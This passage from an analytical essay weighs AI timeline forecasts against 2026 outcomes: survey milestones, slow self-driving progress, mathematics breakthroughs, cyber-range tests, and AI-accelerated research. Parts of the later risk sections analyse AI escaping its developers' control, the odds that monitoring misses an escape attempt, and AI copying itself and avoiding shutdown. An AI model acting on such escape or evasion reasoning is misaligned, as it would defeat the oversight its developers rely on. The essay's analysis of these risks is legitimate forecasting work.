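| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 (2022 survey) | 2022–23 | about three years early |
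| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | – | not yet | not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only 50,000 games | 2034 | 2032 (2022 survey) | not by 2023 | not yet due |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2037 (2022 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | 2026 | 33 years early |

Two of the six milestones came early, one came on time, one is disputed and two are not yet due. Truck driving will probably be late, since freeways are most of a long-haul driver's work and Waymo has just stopped its driverless rides on them. The Go milestone is harder than it sounds. AlphaGo had already beaten one of the best players when the researchers answered, but it had played perhaps a hundred million practice games, compared with about 50,000 in a human champion's lifetime.

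Whether AI met the speech milestone is disputed because the standard is vague. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, had judges grade all 32 milestones in 2023, and they decided AI had matched typical listeners in 2022. But that year the best recogniser still got about a fifth of the words wrong in conversations between friends with a variety of accents. A stricter judge would say AI missed the 2024 date.

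Alexander concluded that the 2016 group had shown no bias, with six milestones early and six late. But his forecast dates differ from those in the original paper. He lists the essay forecast as 2023, which would make it exactly right, but Grace and colleagues give 9.6 years, or 2026. For Go, he lists 2024.5 instead of 2034. Many of his dates fall exactly ten years after the survey, so he probably used the raw answers to one wording of the question, while the paper averages the answers to two.

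With the paper's dates, the 2016 group looks too cautious about what AI would achieve. At least seven of the eleven milestones that the judges marked as reached came more than a year early, and three came within a year of the forecast. Four others were overdue in 2023:

- beating the best *StarCraft* players
- beating the best *Angry Birds* players
- folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant
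- learning half of all Atari games to a novice's standard in 20 minutes

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, within three years, sooner than any other task they were asked about. A sceptic in 2023 could have cited it as an example of slow progress in a subfield, but the delay was not useful evidence about when AGI would arrive.

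The 2022 group did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than they had forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey began. A program beat poker champions in 2019, for example, but the researchers did not expect this until 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones they had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which the researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

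If researchers can barely tell which tasks are hard for AI, then slow progress on a task they thought was easy mainly shows that they misjudged its difficulty.

Small errors in either direction mean little, because the forecasts are imprecise. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance, and others gave its chance by certain years. The answers implied a wait of 17 years under the first wording and 34 under the second. The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The original paper on the 2016 survey gives 2049 for an AI-written bestseller, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives 2059 for the same survey. A subfield that seems three years late could therefore be on time if the question were worded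 differently or the answers were averaged differently.

### Three decades early

Question wording and averaging methods can't explain the error on mathematics. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of those seven. Todd reports that when more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, the median was later, at about 2054.

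Twenty-one months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking program Lean and its library verified the proof. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier still expected the proof in 2035.

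Experts had disagreed widely. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, gave 7% for the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

Whether AI has met the exact milestone is debatable. The 2016 question asked for systems that routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems, and that also think of the theorems to prove. People had posed the problems that AI solved in 2026, and Alpöge was involved in the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and that these proofs don't. Their argument is about what mathematics is for, and doesn't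 dispute that AI found the answers. The 25 Fields medallists who criticised AI companies in September also acknowledge, in a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Even if the full milestone takes another five years, the 2016 forecast will have been 28 years too late.

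A list of milestones written in advance can still leave out the biggest surprises. The survey's 32 milestones did not include protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold surprised veterans such as Janet Thornton.

Suppose the forecaster thinks that AI had a 10% chance of solving such mathematics problems by 2026 if AGI is near and a 2% chance if it is far. That is a ratio of 5 in favour of near. Combined with the ratio of 1.33 in favour of far from self-driving cars, it lowers her probability that AGI is far to 21%. If she thinks mathematics suits AI unusually well, she might instead use 10% and 5%, which gives 40%. In both cases, the early progress in mathematics outweighs the delay in self-driving cars.

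Ordinary benchmark results deserve much less weight. Experts often underestimate how high AI will score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test at the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast that year's progress about equally well. If both groups expected roughly the same results for 2025, those results can't show which group is right about AGI.

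### Moravec's paradox

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry by about 2022, drive trucks by 2027 and prove publishable theorems in 2059, but AI reached mathematics first. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had given a reason to expect that order. He observed that computers can match adults at intelligence tests and board games more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about.

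Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for why perception and movement are harder to automate than abstract reasoning, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People find it difficult because they are bad at it, which makes their performance easier for a machine to match.

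If Moravec is right, the forecaster should expect driving to be late even with AGI near. She might raise her probability of a delay if AGI is near from 0.6 to 0.75. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.07, and the delay raises her probability that AGI is far from 50% to only 52%.

Moravec's paradox holds up well against the 2016 survey, but it is only a rough guide. Sight is far older than writing, yet neural networks beat a trained person at sorting photographs in 2015, seven years before AI could write a decent school essay. *Angry Birds* and *StarCraft* are recent inventions, yet both were still on the list of overdue tasks in 2023. The paradox also doesn't predict how late AI will be to master an old skill.

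Few AI researchers seem to have reasoned as Moravec did. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last machines could take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). The respondents may have been naming the work they respected most. Within three years, AI was writing much of the software at leading companies and proving famous theorems.

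### Do other jobs need as many nines?

Another defence of short timelines is that driving demands unusual vigilance, because a driver can't check decisions the way a programmer can. People are also unusually good at driving. They have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, while Microsoft's professional transcribers got a word wrong about once in 17. An AI system that matches a transcriber may be nowhere near reliable enough to match a driver. If most work is more like transcription than driving, the long effort by Tesla and Waymo to make their cars more reliable is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do most work.

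Karpathy replies that important software also needs many nines of reliability. A payment service that fails once in 10,000 transactions and handles a million a day has 100 failures a day. Reliability was also a weakness of AI agents in early 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the longest software tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time were those that take an expert about 30 minutes. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, so making agents reliable enough for unsupervised professional use might take innovations.

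If a system's mistakes come at a steady rate, making them ten times rarer adds one nine of reliability and lets the system do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. The 30-minute figure had been doubling about every seven months, so a tenfold increase would take 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. That is within Karpathy's estimate of 1.7 to 2.5 years for each nine at Tesla. On this evidence, AI agents were gaining reliability about as fast as self-driving cars.

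They have since sped up. According to Todd, most forecasters expected the 80% figure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Karpathy's view still has some support, because the tasks measured are tidier than real projects, which involve incomplete information and other people, and because 80% is below one nine (90%).

Being able to check results changes the comparison more than speed does. Suppose an AI system solves a programming task only half the time, but a test catches every failure and the system can try again. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. A self-driving car can't retry its failures this way, because it drives each stretch of road only once.

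The checking has to be good, however. If the test wrongly accepts 1% of failures, some of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and more attempts won't fix that. More attempts also won't help if the system misunderstands the task in the same way each time. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, which probably explains part of the speed of progress in 2026. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Software tests are weaker than Lean because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and there is often no quick test at all for a manager's decision or a doctor's treatment plan.

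Moravec's paradox and the checking argument both explain why AI progressed faster in mathematics than in driving, but they lead to different forecasts. If evolution explains the gap, driving's delay is relevant mainly to robots and other machines that move, and AI could do nearly all office work soon. If the lack of a check explains it, office work that nobody can verify quickly will lag too, and driving is a better guide to AGI than it looks. Jobs such as running a business involve little movement and have few reliable tests, so AI's performance at them will help decide between the two explanations. Its poor record at business so far supports the checking argument.

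Companies get reliable software from programmers who often make mistakes, because reviews, tests and gradual releases catch many of the mistakes. An AI system can work under the same checks, so it needs to be only as reliable as a programmer. Karpathy's point is strongest where AI is meant to replace the reviewers too.

### When subfields move together

AI subfields now share methods, so a delay in one no longer comes mostly from problems specific to that subfield. This changes how the delay counts as evidence about when AGI will arrive in several ways.

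Separate results now count for less. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent observations that *n* equally correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between any two subfields is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, ten subfields give about as much evidence as five independent ones. If it is 0.5, they give less evidence than two. This applies to successes as well as delays. ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once, which was closer to one large surprise for the forecasters of 2022 than to five. Enthusiasts who count every benchmark beaten that winter as separate evidence make the same mistake as sceptics who count every delay of the 1970s separately.

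Correlation between subfields also makes it less misleading to pick out a slow one. If ten subfields were independent, at least one would almost certainly be delayed whether AGI was near or far. If they were perfectly correlated, a delay in one would mean a delay in all, so choosing the slowest would make no difference and the ratio would return to 1.33. Real subfields fall somewhere between the two.

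A lag matters most when it persists after a subfield has adopted the common method. In 1975 poor speech recognition showed little about the prospects of AI, because the data and computers it needed did not yet exist. A subfield that still lags in 2026 while using the methods behind the Riemann proof is stronger evidence that AGI is far, because we would expect methods close to AGI to succeed there soon. The forecaster might give such a lag a probability of 0.7 if AGI is far and 0.3 if it is near. That ratio of 2.33 would raise her probability of distant AGI from 50% to 70% and her median wait from 10 years to 19.

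Before using that ratio, she should check whether the subfield has a shortage of its own. Robot builders, for example, are short of recorded movements, and a car's computer can run only a small model. Such shortages make a lag quite likely even if AGI is near. If she raises the probability of a lag given near AGI from 0.3 to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the chance that AGI is far falls to 58%.

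Some of these lags may have a common cause, though. Robots, self-driving cars at unusual roadworks and translation systems for languages with little text all struggle where examples are scarce, while people manage with far fewer. If they do share a cause, the forecaster should treat the three lags as one piece of evidence, but a fairly strong one, because the cause may be a limit of the learning method itself.

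Two tasks in the surveys test this limit directly. Beating the best Go players after 50,000 games and learning Atari games in 20 minutes both require an AI to learn from about as little experience as a person does. In 2023 Alexander's judges found that AI had done neither. A system that did both would weaken the case that slow subfields point to later AGI more than robotaxis in ten more cities would, because engineers can add cities by collecting more data.

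## Do risk timelines depend on the slow subfields?

Someone can believe that AGI is decades away and still expect AI to cause serious harm within a few years. By the inclusion argument, the slowest subfield determines when AGI arrives, at least if AGI is strictly defined. Risk timelines don't depend on the slowest subfield in the same way, because a dangerous system needs only the abilities required to cause a particular harm.

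### The first danger and the last task

Muehlhauser made this distinction in a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, last updated in 2016. He suggested defining high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the American government's list, after no more than six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. But someone worried about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, could choose a few occupations instead, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis. They would then forecast when a machine could match a worker at the 90th percentile after one month of training, at any cost.

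His second target covers fewer jobs but sets a higher standard in each, so AI won't necessarily reach it first. The order depends on when each ability arrives. Suppose AI reaches an expert's level in four abilities on these invented dates:

- breaking into computer systems: 2028
- AI research: 2030
- planning and running long projects: 2034
- skilled handwork in unfamiliar places: 2048

| Outcome | Abilities it needs | Date |
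|---|---|---|
| AI disables computers that a country depends on | breaking into systems | 2028 |
| AI escapes its developers' control | breaking into systems, AI research, planning | 2034 |
| AI makes a weapon in a laboratory without human help | planning, handwork | 2048 |
| AGI, strictly defined | all four | 2048 |

Each outcome arrives when AI gains the last ability that outcome requires. The first danger arrives in 2028, the earliest date in the top three rows and twenty years before AGI.

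If robotics takes ten extra years, AGI moves from 2048 to 2058, but the first danger stays in 2028. If AI instead takes ten extra years to learn to break into systems, the first danger moves to 2038 and the AGI date doesn't change. So a slow subfield should change a risk timeline only if the danger requires what that subfield provides. People can also supply a missing ability. With a human accomplice who has laboratory skills, the AI would not need to do the handwork in the third row, and that row's date would move forward to 2034.

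Uncertainty about the dates tends to widen the gap between the first danger and AGI. If each of the four abilities independently has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance that at least one has arrived by then is 94%, and the chance that all four have is 6%. If the abilities depend on the same methods and tend to arrive together, both chances move towards 50%. Shared architectures may therefore bring the first danger and AGI closer together.

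AI that does research could also narrow the gap by speeding up work on everything else. If progress doubles in speed once AI masters research in 2030, planning arrives in 2032 and handwork in 2039, so AGI comes 11 years after the first danger instead of 20. Robot builders might gain less, because they lack recorded movements, which better algorithms don't supply.

A sceptic can object that nobody knows every ability a danger requires. Robotaxis failed at roadworks because they handled unusual situations badly, and an AI system attacking a defended network will face unusual situations too. If the same weakness in how AI learns causes trouble in both cases, slow progress on driving is evidence about the danger, even though the attack involves none. This objection is hard to assess in general, but we can check it against the abilities that worried forecasters usually name.

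### Computer attacks

Breaking into computer systems requires no physical manipulation, and AI has improved at it very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time.

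The institute had spent five months building this range and, unlike in its earlier ranges, had not planted a weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the same week that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways.

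The test was easier than a real attack because no security staff were defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result doesn't mean that anyone with the public version could break into a real company, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. But the safeguards would not protect against someone who stole the model, and a developer may run its own copies without them.

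Models are less dependable against real targets. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also none in the top tier, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI.

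These results weaken the sceptic's objection but don't refute it. Two models found their own way through a hardened network despite whatever limits robotaxis at roadworks. The same limitation may still hinder them against alert defenders, whom the test did not include.

### AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in the second half of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It compared the company's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

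Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Taken at face value, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that the help raises its pace by another 60%. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the help adds only about 30%.

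Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI had automated some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

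Both companies could be right about themselves. Speeding up one task in a research project saves at most the time that task takes. Suppose AI makes programming ten times faster. If programming takes 40% of a project's time, the project will take 64% as long, and research will go about 1.6 times as fast. If programming takes 10%, research will go only about 1.1 times as fast. The inclusion argument therefore applies within AI research too, because the steps that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run or deciding which one to try, limit the gain.

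A month later Google seemed less sure of its conclusion. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later systems. A chief executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it is hard to reconcile with a report of no significant acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) falls between the two, describing coding agents that speed up research but perform unevenly.

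In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz writes that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolating from the fastest recent stretch has failed before, as it did for speech recognition after 2004. METR is more restrained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

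AI research depends on almost nothing from slow physical subfields like driving and robotics, because its experiments run on computers. So even if Google's October estimate is the better one for the industry, delays in those subfields don't explain why.

### Biology

Biology is different, because a person who wants to make a biological weapon has to do delicate work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices working in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models. About 5.2% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within chance.

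The result fits a wider pattern in science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab work. A model can explain a procedure, but the person still has to learn how to carry it out, and many of the mistakes are hard to describe in words.

So this is the clearest case in which a slow physical skill may delay a danger. The trial shows less than it seems to, though, for three reasons:

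- Only about nine of the 153 people finished the core tasks, so the numbers are small. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on completion runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which leaves room for AI to have nearly doubled the success rate.
- The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was significant.
- The novices used models that are now well over a year old, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who already have the manual skills.

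A forecaster could reasonably expect AI-assisted biological attacks by novices to come later than cyberattacks. She should be less sure of this order when the attackers have training, because they would need only knowledge and planning from AI, and those are not slow subfields.

### How reliable does a dangerous system have to be?

A robotaxi must almost never fail, and reaching that standard takes years of work to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten again and again. An attacker, though, can often fail many times. Someone whose attempts work one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent tries. If reliability is the only thing holding AI back, it may become useful to attackers well before it is reliable enough for work like driving.

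The reply is that a large plan has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. The table shows the chance of completing a hypothetical plan with 50 steps. The last column assumes that the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or defenders catch it, and that they catch one failed attempt in five.

| Success rate per step | One attempt | Thirty attempts | Trying until caught |
|---|---|---|---|
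| 90% | 0.5% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 8% | 91% | 29% |
| 99% | 61% | over 99.9% | 88% |

Repeated attempts make up for a good deal of an agent's unreliability, but for much less if somebody notices the failures. Recovering from mistakes also helps. If an agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of succeeding on a single attempt rises from 8% to 28%.

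How reliable an AI system must be to cause harm depends on the danger. Criminals who attack thousands of companies lose little when one attack fails. A single failure matters more for an AI system trying to escape its developers' control, as it does for a robotaxi, because developers who catch it can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. But their monitoring has to be reliable too. If they catch 99% of attempts but don't understand the cause well enough to stop the next one, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one of the first 100.

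Reliability at computer attacks is also improving faster than reliability at driving did. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the length of cyber task leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. If mistakes come at a steady rate, that is one extra nine of reliability about every 16 months, compared with the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy remembered from Tesla. The estimate covers little more than a year, and practising on simulated networks is much cheaper for models than practising on roads is for cars.

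An unreliable AI system can be dangerous even if it isn't attacking anyone. For example, a company might let one run part of a power grid too early, and the system's mistakes could cause harm. In this case, better reliability lowers the risk, and its timing depends on how soon people hand over control.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over control slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took about forty years.

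Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Another example is self-driving cars, which engineers could improve only by putting them on the road, collecting data and gradually extending the service.

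Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will remain bad at slow subfields such as driving and medicine. They argue that an AI system becomes dangerous mainly when it has power, and that people won't give it much power until it has proved reliable in less important jobs. In their view, a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail at smaller tasks first. They also think that people can control very capable systems with familiar methods, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdown.

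The essay is persuasive about harms that can happen only if somebody permits the use of AI. For example, regulators decide whether a robotaxi may use a freeway, and hospitals decide which tools their doctors use. The 2026 evidence is most relevant to three areas where permission matters less.

The first is misuse, since attackers don't wait for a regulator to approve their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders have the same tools, and that automated searches for software flaws have historically helped defenders more. Software companies can scan their own code before release, which supports this argument, but many organisations take months to install a fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

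AI companies' own laboratories are another such place. Anthropic can use its models for research before releasing them to the public, and any acceleration of the kind METR measured happens before customers see the product. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has its own bottlenecks, as Google's October report suggests, and that companies can audit and restrict the systems they use internally. But slow adoption in hospitals and on roads doesn't limit adoption inside a company whose staff build the technology and have strong reasons to use it early.

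The two sides agree more on this than their labels suggest. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and others who had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company, would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

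Competition also weakens the claim that people will trust AI only after it has proved reliable. A firm or an army that fears a rival may hand decisions to AI before it has good evidence that doing so is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the cost of accidents to restrain this, as happened when Cruise collapsed after its 2023 crash. But this works only if accidents are visible and small enough to learn from, which is more likely with cars than with military systems or unreleased models.

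### What the sceptics and the worried disagreed about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied how people weigh such arguments. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts on the subject who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

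| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups almost agreed on the probability of powerful AI, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. So the date of AGI was not their main disagreement, at least over a period as long as this century. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and expected a "long tail" of tasks to still require people even after AI could do most cognitive work.

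These sceptics expected the opposite order from the invented example, in which the first danger came twenty years before AGI. They thought AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work centuries before it would take over from humans. Part of the difference depends on which danger one has in mind. Disabling a power grid takes far fewer abilities than displacing humanity, so a forecaster can expect the first soon and the second very late. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

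Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability turned out to be weak cruxes, meaning they would have changed few minds. Robotaxi delays would presumably have changed even fewer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

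The institute gives an example of how informative a good question can be for one person. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. She would raise her risk estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The event would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, compared with the 1.33 that an illustrative forecaster might give the delay in self-driving cars.

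The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities in the real world would make them more concerned. The AI Security Institute's December results are the kind of evidence they asked for, though breaking into a simulated network is not the same as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The worried group would be reassured if years passed without such abilities appearing.

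The groups' answers to these questions rested on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the spread of humans across the continents, which drove many large mammals to extinction. Neither class contains a slow subfield, which helps explain why eight weeks of debate about AI's progress changed the two groups' views so little.
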